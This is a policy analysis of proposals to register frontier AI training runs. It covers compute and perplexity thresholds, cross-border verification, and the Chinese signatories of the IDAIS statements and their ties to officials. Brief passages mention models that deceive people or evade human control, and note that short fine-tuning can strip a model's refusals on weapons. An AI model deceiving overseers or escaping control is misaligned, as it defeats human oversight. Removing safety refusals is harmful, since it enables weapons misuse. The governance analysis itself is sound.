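Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, accelerated by 40% in October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these developments caused the acceleration, but it fits the view that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, explains less of a model's ability than it used to.

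A capability threshold avoids these problems because it applies regardless of how a model became good at writing attack code. But developers have already used much of the training computation by the time they have a version to test.

Compute therefore works better as the trigger for registering a training run, and capability for registering a finished model. CFG recommends combining them in interim thresholds that experts would revise as the science improves. EU law already does something similar, with computation creating the presumption and evidence about capability able to overturn it. The Beijing phrase "compute or capability" allows for the same arrangement if it means that either is enough.

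### Perplexity as a yardstick

One measure lies between the two, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American laboratories, discussed it in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives two possible next tokens a probability of one half each has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

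Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they had met an agreed milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

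Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they arrange training or format the test. A cap on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains.

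The figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. oaoage gives o3 a loss of about 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137, so a register with its threshold at 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

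Perplexity also depends on how a laboratory divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one in four, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities per token are 4 and 2. Davidmanheim warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. A regulator could instead measure perplexity per character on a common test set. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble one fairly easily.

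Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler version, so they want competent auditors to read the training code and data. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

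The exchange concerns limits that companies would adopt themselves, and a government register would not need the measure to be as accurate. A wrong limit may halt useful work or allow dangerous work to continue, whereas a badly placed registration threshold mostly leads to unnecessary forms or missing entries. Developers already track loss during training, so reporting it would take little effort, but they would lose some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. None of the IDAIS statements specifies who could read the entries in a register.

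Perplexity looks like a useful supplement to compute for deciding who must register, but a poor replacement. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered it much better than compute alone because it reflects more efficient training. But Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

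### Open-weight models and their derivatives

A government loses most of its control over distribution once a model's weights are public, because people can run the model in countries with no register. Denying market access is also a weak penalty, because a developer who gives a model away doesn't need foreign customers. Registering the training run matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since it may be the government's only warning before the weights are published.

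The EU exempts providers of open-source models from certain documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, according to Mayer Brown. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies that keep a model in-house cannot assume they are exempt. A register that covered both open-source and in-house models would remove the temptation to choose how, or whether, to release a model in order to avoid filing.

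A registration threshold is harder to apply to models built from other models. Suppose a rule counts all the computation behind a model, and a developer publishes one that is above the threshold. A hobbyist who trains it for one more afternoon then has a new model that is also above the threshold. The Oxford signatories would have required the hobbyist to register. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That limit spares the hobbyist those duties but does not settle who counts as having trained the new model.

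An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of covered models. They would themselves be covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that means 50 trillion tokens, more than the original training data in the example above. Almost no derivative would reach that threshold, yet removing a model's refusal to help with weapons takes only a short burst of training. A compute threshold for derivatives therefore keeps the register manageable but misses some of the most worrying cases. A capability threshold would catch more of them in principle, but only if somebody found and tested each derivative.

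### Trusting another state's register

If China and the United States each kept a register, each would want to know that the other's was accurate and complete. Accuracy is easier to check than completeness. Suppose a laboratory declares that the example run used 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 10,000 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, the run should take about 52 days. If the data centre's records show the chips working for 100 days, they could have performed about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The difference is large enough for an undeclared second run above the European threshold.

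The same chips can train a model or run one to answer customers' questions, so their use may be innocent. Inspectors would have to tell training apart from ordinary use, and Scher and colleagues start their monitoring scheme with that distinction.

Checking that the register is complete is harder, because a secret training run leaves no entry to inspect. At the same rate, about 3,200 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in three months, so a verifier has to look for chips as well as check paperwork. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would need about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but almost 50 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A register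 with the European threshold could therefore allow much larger unmonitored clusters and would need fewer inspections.

The IDAIS signatories in Venice named three kinds of verification: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They expected comprehensive verification only "eventually".

Audits are the most mature method because they depend more on access than on new technology. The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. A domestic regulator can order a company to grant that access, but a foreign inspector needs the host government's consent, and a laboratory may fear that the inspector will take its trade secrets.

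Audit trails could reduce that fear. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, along with cryptographic proofs that can confirm an event happened without exposing the model's weights or data. A similar log could record which chips took part in a training run and for how long. However, Dong thinks verifiable safety is at an early stage, and its tools and rules are far from settled. A log would also miss any run on chips that were never connected to it.

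Hardware mechanisms could help with that problem if every advanced chip carried one, but they are the least mature. Scher and colleagues' proposed coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant versions, and inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until then. Scher and colleagues believe the whole scheme would be technically sufficient today, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Dong thinks rivals should build such tools without waiting to trust each other, and cites the Cold War, when the superpowers relied on seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because they lacked that trust.

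## Who are the Chinese signatories, and what have they argued on their own?

Seventeen people from institutions in mainland China signed at least one of the three IDAIS statements that ask for registration. Thirteen of them signed the Oxford or Beijing statement, which both include a threshold. Most are university scientists or work at state-backed institutes, and a few also advise the government. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan also asked for registration in a 2023 paper they wrote with Western colleagues. In their own speeches and articles, the best-known signatories warn of catastrophe and call for research money and international cooperation, but say very little about registering models.

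### How many signed, and where they work

The table counts signatories by the employer that IDAIS lists beside their names. It leaves out people at institutions outside China, such as Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. It lists the groups in order from the furthest from the Chinese state to the closest.

| Group | Signatories | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
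| Companies | Zhang Peng and Tang Jie (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital), Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent organisation | Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Universities | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, He Tianxing and Xu Wei (Tsinghua), Yang Yaodong (Peking University), Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
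| State-backed institutes | Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Lab) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Policy advisers and former officials | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ministry think tank | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 25 people | **4** | **13** | **12** | **15** |

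The Venice total depends on whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed. The IDAIS list for that meeting omits him, which would make the total eleven, but FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks him as a signatory. Tsinghua AIR, his own institute, reported that he attended in person, and the news site Futurism named him when it described the calibre of the signatories. The omission is probably a clerical error, so the table includes him. However, FAR.AI's page also has faults. It marks only Fu Ying as a signatory of the Shanghai statement, which 32 people signed, and it marks Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum as a signatory in Oxford, although his name is missing from the list that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published at the time.

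For the London statement of April 2026, Tsinghua University names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. There may well have been others.

The table's grouping is rough. Chinese universities are closer to the state than it might suggest, since their presidents are generally Communist Party officials (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Some people also belong in two rows. Tang Jie is Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. Zhang HongJiang is listed as BAAI's chairman in the Berkeley centre's version of the Oxford list and as its founding chairman in the IDAIS version. Tsinghua AIR calls him an adviser to BAAI and a visiting professor at Tsinghua. Huang Tiejun was BAAI's chairman by the Beijing meeting, so Zhang's tie to the academy may have been fairly loose by then.

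Chinese signatories made up 4 of 19 in Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 12 of 32 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Only the Beijing statement, which contains the fullest version of the registration demand, had a Chinese majority. This counts against the view that registration was a Western proposal with only token Chinese support. But the lists don't show who first suggested the clause, and a meeting in Beijing was always likely to draw more people from Beijing.

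### Who signed the registration demand, and who came later

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang signed all three statements that contain the demand. Nine more people signed in Beijing, including Xue Lan, Fu Ying, everyone in the company row except Tang Jie and Zhu Yibo, and two more leaders of BAAI. Of the three statements, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Lab signed only the one from Venice, where the registration clause had no threshold. Lu and He later signed the Shanghai statement as well.

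Eight of the fifteen Chinese signatories in Shanghai were new: Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong and Hu Naying. The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement does not mention registration, so their signatures alone do not show that they support it. Gao Qiqi, however, had already asked for registration in the 2023 paper he co-wrote.

Ten of the seventeen earlier signatories did not sign in Shanghai, including Zeng Yi and everyone from BAAI. The choice of host explains this better than a change of mind would. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting and supplied three signatories there, then two in Venice and none in Shanghai. The Shanghai AI Lab supplied none in Beijing, two in Venice and two in Shanghai, where it co-hosted. The other Shanghai host was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads and where He Tianxing and Xu Wei are principal investigators.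 The choice of host doesn't explain as easily why the Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, is not on the list, since he attended the Shanghai meeting and two of his researchers signed the statement.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying are the signatories closest to a regulator. They work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, where Wei directs the AI institute. The ministry also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, for which CAICT provides the secretariat. Wei chairs the alliance's general working group, and Hu chairs a governance group within its safety committee.

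On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CAICT's president led the launch of a set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. CAICT planned to implement them with the companies through disclosure and testing, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025). So Wei and Hu signed a call for compulsory safety evaluations while their employer was preparing a voluntary version. Hu has remained active abroad and is listed with her CAICT post in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). But on the first four signatory lists, nobody from a ministry think tank signed a text that demands registration.

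### The companies that signed and the ones that did not

Developers' signatures differ from professors' because developers would have to register their models. Among the developers, Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, has the longest record of signing. Zhang Peng, its founder and chief executive, signed the Beijing statement, and Tang Jie signed in Venice. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang and Brian Tse among the initial signatories of an appeal for international limits on AI.

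At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer and colleagues explain that companies promised to set concrete risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Under the commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Zhipu would give up both choices under a government register, so the two IDAIS signatures from Zhipu, which Zhang and Tang gave as individuals, went further than the company's pledge.

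Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed in Beijing, which is the company's only signature. Tian Tian's company RealAI specialises in AI security and might gain business from stricter rules. Edward Tian Suning is an investor. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed only in Shanghai.

Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot AI or MiniMax signed any of the first four statements. Baidu's only link to the statements is Zhang Ya-Qin, its former president. These companies include most of China's best-known model developers, so a threshold register would heavily affect firms whose staff have never publicly endorsed it at IDAIS.

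The organisers decide whom to invite, so these companies' absence does not mean they refused to take part. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among seventeen firms that signed the industry alliance's December 2024 safety commitments. They may prefer to make promises at home, through a body under their own ministry, but a foreign negotiator could not assume from this that they would accept a register.

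### Advisory posts

Xue Lan has the clearest role in advising the government of all the signatories. He is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on China's domestic rules. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body for the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He was the lead drafter of a paper that several Chinese institutions issued in July 2024, which presented AI safety as a global public good. The Venice statement used that idea as its title two months later, although the Oxford signatories had already used the phrase in 2023.

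Such advisers supply ideas and drafts that ministries can adopt or ignore. Xue has put a general principle about human control into a semi-official document published by a ministry's advisory body. But requiring companies to register training runs would need a regulator willing to issue and enforce the rule.

Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019, before the dialogues began, she led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and controllability. IDAIS lists her without an affiliation. Her main value to the group is probably diplomatic, since she knows how officials would receive a proposal and how to present it abroad.

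Yao's influence rests on prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner and runs two Tsinghua bodies, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. The undergraduate programme named after him has trained many founders of Chinese AI companies. President Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024. The letter makes him harder to dismiss as an outsider, though it does not endorse his views on regulation. Singer and colleagues do not mention a seat on any government committee in their profile of Yao, but he, Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

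Zeng Yi is primarily a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety, and sits on the national committee for the governance of new-generation AI, which helps shape policy. He also served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, and the Beijing and Venice lists include that membership beside his name.

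Zeng was on the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Bengio led, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. These repeated appearances suggest that the Chinese side of the debate depends on a fairly small circle. A foreign reader could overestimate support for an idea by counting each endorsement from Yao, Xue or Zeng as a separate source.

### A joint paper that asks for registration

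The best evidence outside IDAIS that the scientists support registration is *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Four of its 24 authors worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who was then at the East China University of Political Science and Law.

The authors argued that AI might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe or test them properly. They wanted governments to gain "comprehensive insight into AI development", and their first measure was requiring developers to register models. They also proposed whistleblower protection, incident reports, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. The monitoring resembles the Oxford signatories' proposal for large data centres.

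The paper does not attach a threshold to registration. However, it recommends sparing small and predictable models from undue bureaucracy and concentrating on a small number of the most powerful systems, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers. A register that followed this advice would need a threshold to separate the two groups. The paper also calls for safety standards that depend on what a model can do, and for regulators to examine advanced systems before deployment for abilities such as copying themselves or breaking into computers.

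For exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could evade human control, the paper called for governments to be ready to license development, pause it if worrying abilities appeared, and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Registration was the mildest of the paper's proposals, and three of China's most prominent voices on AI signed on to all of them.

The paper adds little to the IDAIS signatures as evidence of what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin think. It came out in the same month as the Oxford meeting, six of its authors signed the Oxford statement, and both texts include a request that developers spend a third of their AI research budget on safety. It is more informative about Xue and Gao, neither of whom signed in Oxford. Xue had endorsed registration five months before he signed the Beijing statement, so he presumably did not agree to it there just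 to preserve consensus. Yao and Xue also co-wrote a later version, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024.

But a paper with 24 authors has some of the same limits as a joint statement. Registration takes up part of one sentence, and an author who cared mainly about loss of control could have accepted that sentence without a strong view on registration.

### What they say without their Western colleagues

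Two weeks after the Beijing dialogue, Zhang Ya-Qin spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing where senior officials meet business leaders. He argued that the risks of AI were still manageable but would rise quickly as it spread from information into the physical and biological worlds. He said developers should "simultaneously develop and govern" and spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*.

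In Oxford, Zhang had signed a statement calling on developers to devote at least a third of their AI research spending to safety. If both figures refer to the same budget, a company that spends 900 million yuan on AI would put 300 million toward safety under the Oxford statement and 90 million under Zhang's proposal. He may have thought the lower figure more realistic for an audience of executives and officials. If so, the joint statements could overstate what their Chinese signatories would press for at home.

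Zhang's five proposals of 2024 also included tiered governance, with stricter rules for riskier systems. That is compatible with a registration threshold, since a regulator needs some way to sort models into tiers. But a government could sort them when a company releases a product, in which case it would learn nothing about training runs.

He has been more confident about the influence of the joint statements. At the Venice meeting he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policies and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He gave no example, and as a convener he had an interest in making the claim.

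Yao's public warnings are much starker. At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. Unless people acted, he said, "we are going to be eliminated". The event had government backing, so he voices his alarm to official Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones. In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

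Zeng has been just as direct, telling the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The pause letter is the closest thing he has signed outside IDAIS to a rule on training runs above a threshold, although it uses GPT-4 as the threshold instead of a number.

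MIRI wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence and collected encouraging remarks for its memo, so the memo is not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. The quotations show that Yao and Zeng take the danger seriously, but not what either man wants a regulator to do about a laboratory that is about to start a large training run. Someone who fears extinction could favour a register, a ban, more safety research or a treaty.

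Fu Ying's position differs slightly. In an English-language article for the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025, she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models against Bengio, who had warned that publishing powerful ones could lead to disaster. Fu accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. Her view is in tension with the Oxford clause on open-source copies, which she had not signed. It is compatible with the Beijing clause she had signed, because a developer could register a training run with the government and still publish the finished model.

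### The panel with Senator Sanders

On 30 April 2026, less than two weeks after the London dialogue, Xue and Zeng spoke about existential risks from AI at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had signed in Oxford and Shanghai, and David Krueger, one of Xue's co-authors on the 2023 paper. Xue and Zeng had an unusually good opportunity there to put a regulatory demand to American politicians.

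Xue described China's approach as a system in which government and industry work together and regulators learn as they go, beginning with broad principles and adding specific rules as the technology develops. He proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could collaborate on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and share systems for monitoring risk. All four speakers agreed that loss of control was plausible and that governments were doing too little about it.

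*US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a short news item from Xue's own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, does not mention registration or thresholds. An item this short might omit a passing remark, but it would probably have included a central proposal. The closest idea in it is shared monitoring of risk, which, by this account, Xue did not connect to a register.

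Xue's preference for flexible rules might explain why. A legal threshold commits a regulator to a number or a test before anyone knows how well it will work, whereas he described a government that starts with principles and tightens them later. A register could still fit his approach if officials made entries voluntary at first and compulsory afterwards. He may also have thought an American audience would be more receptive to joint research than to a Chinese scholar's ideas about what American companies should have to file.

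### Texts for readers in China

Chinese readers can easily find the registration demand. Zhang's institute at Tsinghua published the whole Oxford statement in Chinese and introduced the Chinese signatories by their posts and academic honours. Its Venice article went further and listed model registration in the summary above the statement. That article was a repost from the Safe AI Forum's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, so the organisers wrote it, but the institute published it under its own name. Nobody involved seems to have considered the demand too sensitive for a domestic audience.

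A document from February 2025 is more revealing because Chinese institutions issued it without foreign co-signatories. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the Paris event where CnAISDA presented it. The document calls for the international community to stay informed about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing signatories had given almost exactly these two purposes for registration a year earlier, but the document does not include a register.

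Its English and Chinese versions also differ on thresholds. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (*yujing*) about such systems, without mentioning thresholds. The drafters had a Chinese term available, since the Chinese text of the Venice statement uses *yujing yuzhi* (early-warning threshold). Perhaps a translator carelessly added or dropped a word. Even so, a Chinese official who read only the Chinese version would find a general request to watch for dangerous systems, with no threshold that would trigger duties for a company.

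Zeng's more recent work for Chinese readers is about the conduct of scientists, whereas a registration rule would bind the companies that own the computers. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had signed the Shanghai statement, launched an international research network on AI development and governance, with a joint statement on the responsibilities of researchers. The Chinese text, posted on the website of the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, urges researchers to take a long view, contribute to policy and guard ethical boundaries.

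Singer and colleagues based their study of this group on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. They describe warnings, principles, new institutions and calls for international standards, but no campaign by any of the signatories for a register of large models. They were studying how CnAISDA came about and had no particular reason to look for such a campaign. Still, if Xue or Yao had personally campaigned for registration inside China, it would be surprising if the researchers had missed it.

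## How do the statements reach Chinese officials?

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have twice presented a statement in person to senior Chinese officials, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The organisers did not publish the officials' names, and neither they nor the Chinese authorities have reported anyone raising registration at either meeting. Several Chinese signatories also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose founding document repeats IDAIS wording almost exactly but leaves out registration.

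| Occasion | Who took part | Chinese officials | Reported subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, 11 March 2024 | IDAIS participants, company heads | Senior officials, no names given | Red lines, existential risk, international cooperation |
| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | IDAIS participants, company executives | Senior officials, no names given | The Shanghai statement and deception by AI |
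| Reception in Shanghai, 24 July 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie | Chen Jining, Shanghai party secretary | Development, safety and global governance |
| Meeting during the World AI Conference (WAIC), July 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Long Teng, vice minister of science and technology, and colleagues | Human control of AI, cooperation |
| CnAISDA session at WAIC, 26 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and others | Wu Wei, executive vice mayor of Shanghai, and Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency | International work on AI safety |

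### The presentations in Beijing and Shanghai

In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to officials and chief executives the day after agreeing the text. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers named only one guest, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI. They did not say how many officials came, which ministries they worked for or how senior they were.

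The organisers reported the officials' enthusiasm, but they had an interest in describing a warm reception and didn't say which part of the statement the officials liked. An official could welcome a ban on AI systems that help design biological weapons without wanting Chinese companies to register their training runs. The organisers said the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, and agreeing to that commits a ministry to much less than imposing a new duty on companies would.

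Press accounts of the officials' role differ. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* said that officials attended the meeting and described their presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". A New York Times report, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, said that the group briefed senior officials on its discussion. The New York Times account fits the organisers' timetable better, since the officials arrived after the scientists had agreed their text.

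Officials can attend a briefing simply to find out what others are proposing. Their presence shows that somebody in government thought the scientists worth hearing and saw no harm in being associated with them, but a foreign ministry would be assuming too much if it took their attendance as approval of each proposal.

According to IDAIS, the scientists in Shanghai met senior officials and company executives after their technical discussions, presented the statement and argued for a globally coordinated approach to deception by AI systems. The organisers did not describe the officials' reaction this time. Registration was probably not on the agenda, because it was not among the statement's main demands.

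Both presentations followed dialogues held in China. In Venice, the scientists gave their statement to a group of policymakers, but the organisers mentioned no serving Chinese officials among them. Tsinghua AIR's report on the London dialogue describes no meeting with Chinese officials either. The Venice and London statements may have reached Chinese officials through the Chinese participants or by email, but there is no public record of it. Of the three statements that ask for registration, only the Beijing one is known to have been given to Chinese officials directly by the scientists.

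### Hinton's meetings in July 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Concordia AI believes that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 was his first visit to China. If so, he cannot have met the officials in person in Beijing in 2024, although the organisers counted him among that meeting's attendees.

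On 24 July, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Chen belongs to the Politburo, a body of 24 leading party officials, and is the most senior official named in connection with any of these meetings. Andrew Yao, an IDAIS convener, also attended, as did the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft.

Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and said he wanted a governance framework that would make it beneficial, safe and equitable. His guests praised Shanghai's progress and hoped for more cooperation. Concordia AI's summary adds that the guests said progress "must be balanced with safety". Neither summary mentions a specific risk, the IDAIS statement or registration.

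This seems more likely to have been a reception for WAIC's best-known guests than one of the meetings with officials that IDAIS reported. Schmidt and Mundie had signed none of the IDAIS statements, and the city described its visitors as experts attending WAIC. It could still have been one of the reported meetings, since it took place during the dialogue and two of the guests were signatories.

Hinton's meeting with Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, came closer to the scientists' concerns. Long said that China attached great importance to both AI development and AI safety. Hinton replied that AI posed several risks and "must remain under human control", and called safety a promising area for cooperation between countries. The official readout does not specify the risks. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably discussed the same dangers as in his public speeches at WAIC, which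 focused on loss of control. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show whether he proposed a remedy.

Official readouts rarely give a full account of a conversation, so Hinton or Yao could have mentioned registration in either meeting. Foreign governments can take the meetings as evidence that a Politburo member and a vice minister were willing to be seen discussing AI safety with people who had signed calls for registration. But because the readouts don't mention registration, it remains unclear what either official thinks of it.

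### CnAISDA and its founders

The most lasting link between the signatories and the state is CnAISDA, a network of eight Chinese institutions. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. These government-backed bodies study AI risks, and some also test models.

Singer and colleagues trace some of the enthusiasm for a Chinese institute to a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Comments by Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, led several Chinese panellists to support the idea. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted.

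The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China was excluded at least partly because it had no such institute. CnAISDA was therefore partly a way for China to take part in these discussions.

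It launched publicly on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. China's vice premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as President Xi Jinping's special envoy, but the government delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, whose author attended several side events. That account does not place Zhang at the launch.

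At least one person from each of seven of CnAISDA's eight member institutions has signed an IDAIS statement. The exception is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a body under the industry ministry that works on industrial development, including semiconductors and military technology.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names seven CnAISDA leaders: Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zhou Bowen. All except Zhou had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had signed at least two that ask for registration. Fu's position is informal. She has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, but its website doesn't list her.

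### What survived in the founding document

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is the best evidence that ideas from the dialogues entered a text with some official backing. In Venice, the IDAIS signatories wrote that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and should set early-warning thresholds. Five months later, the English version of the CnAISDA document contained the same two ideas in the same order and nearly the same words.

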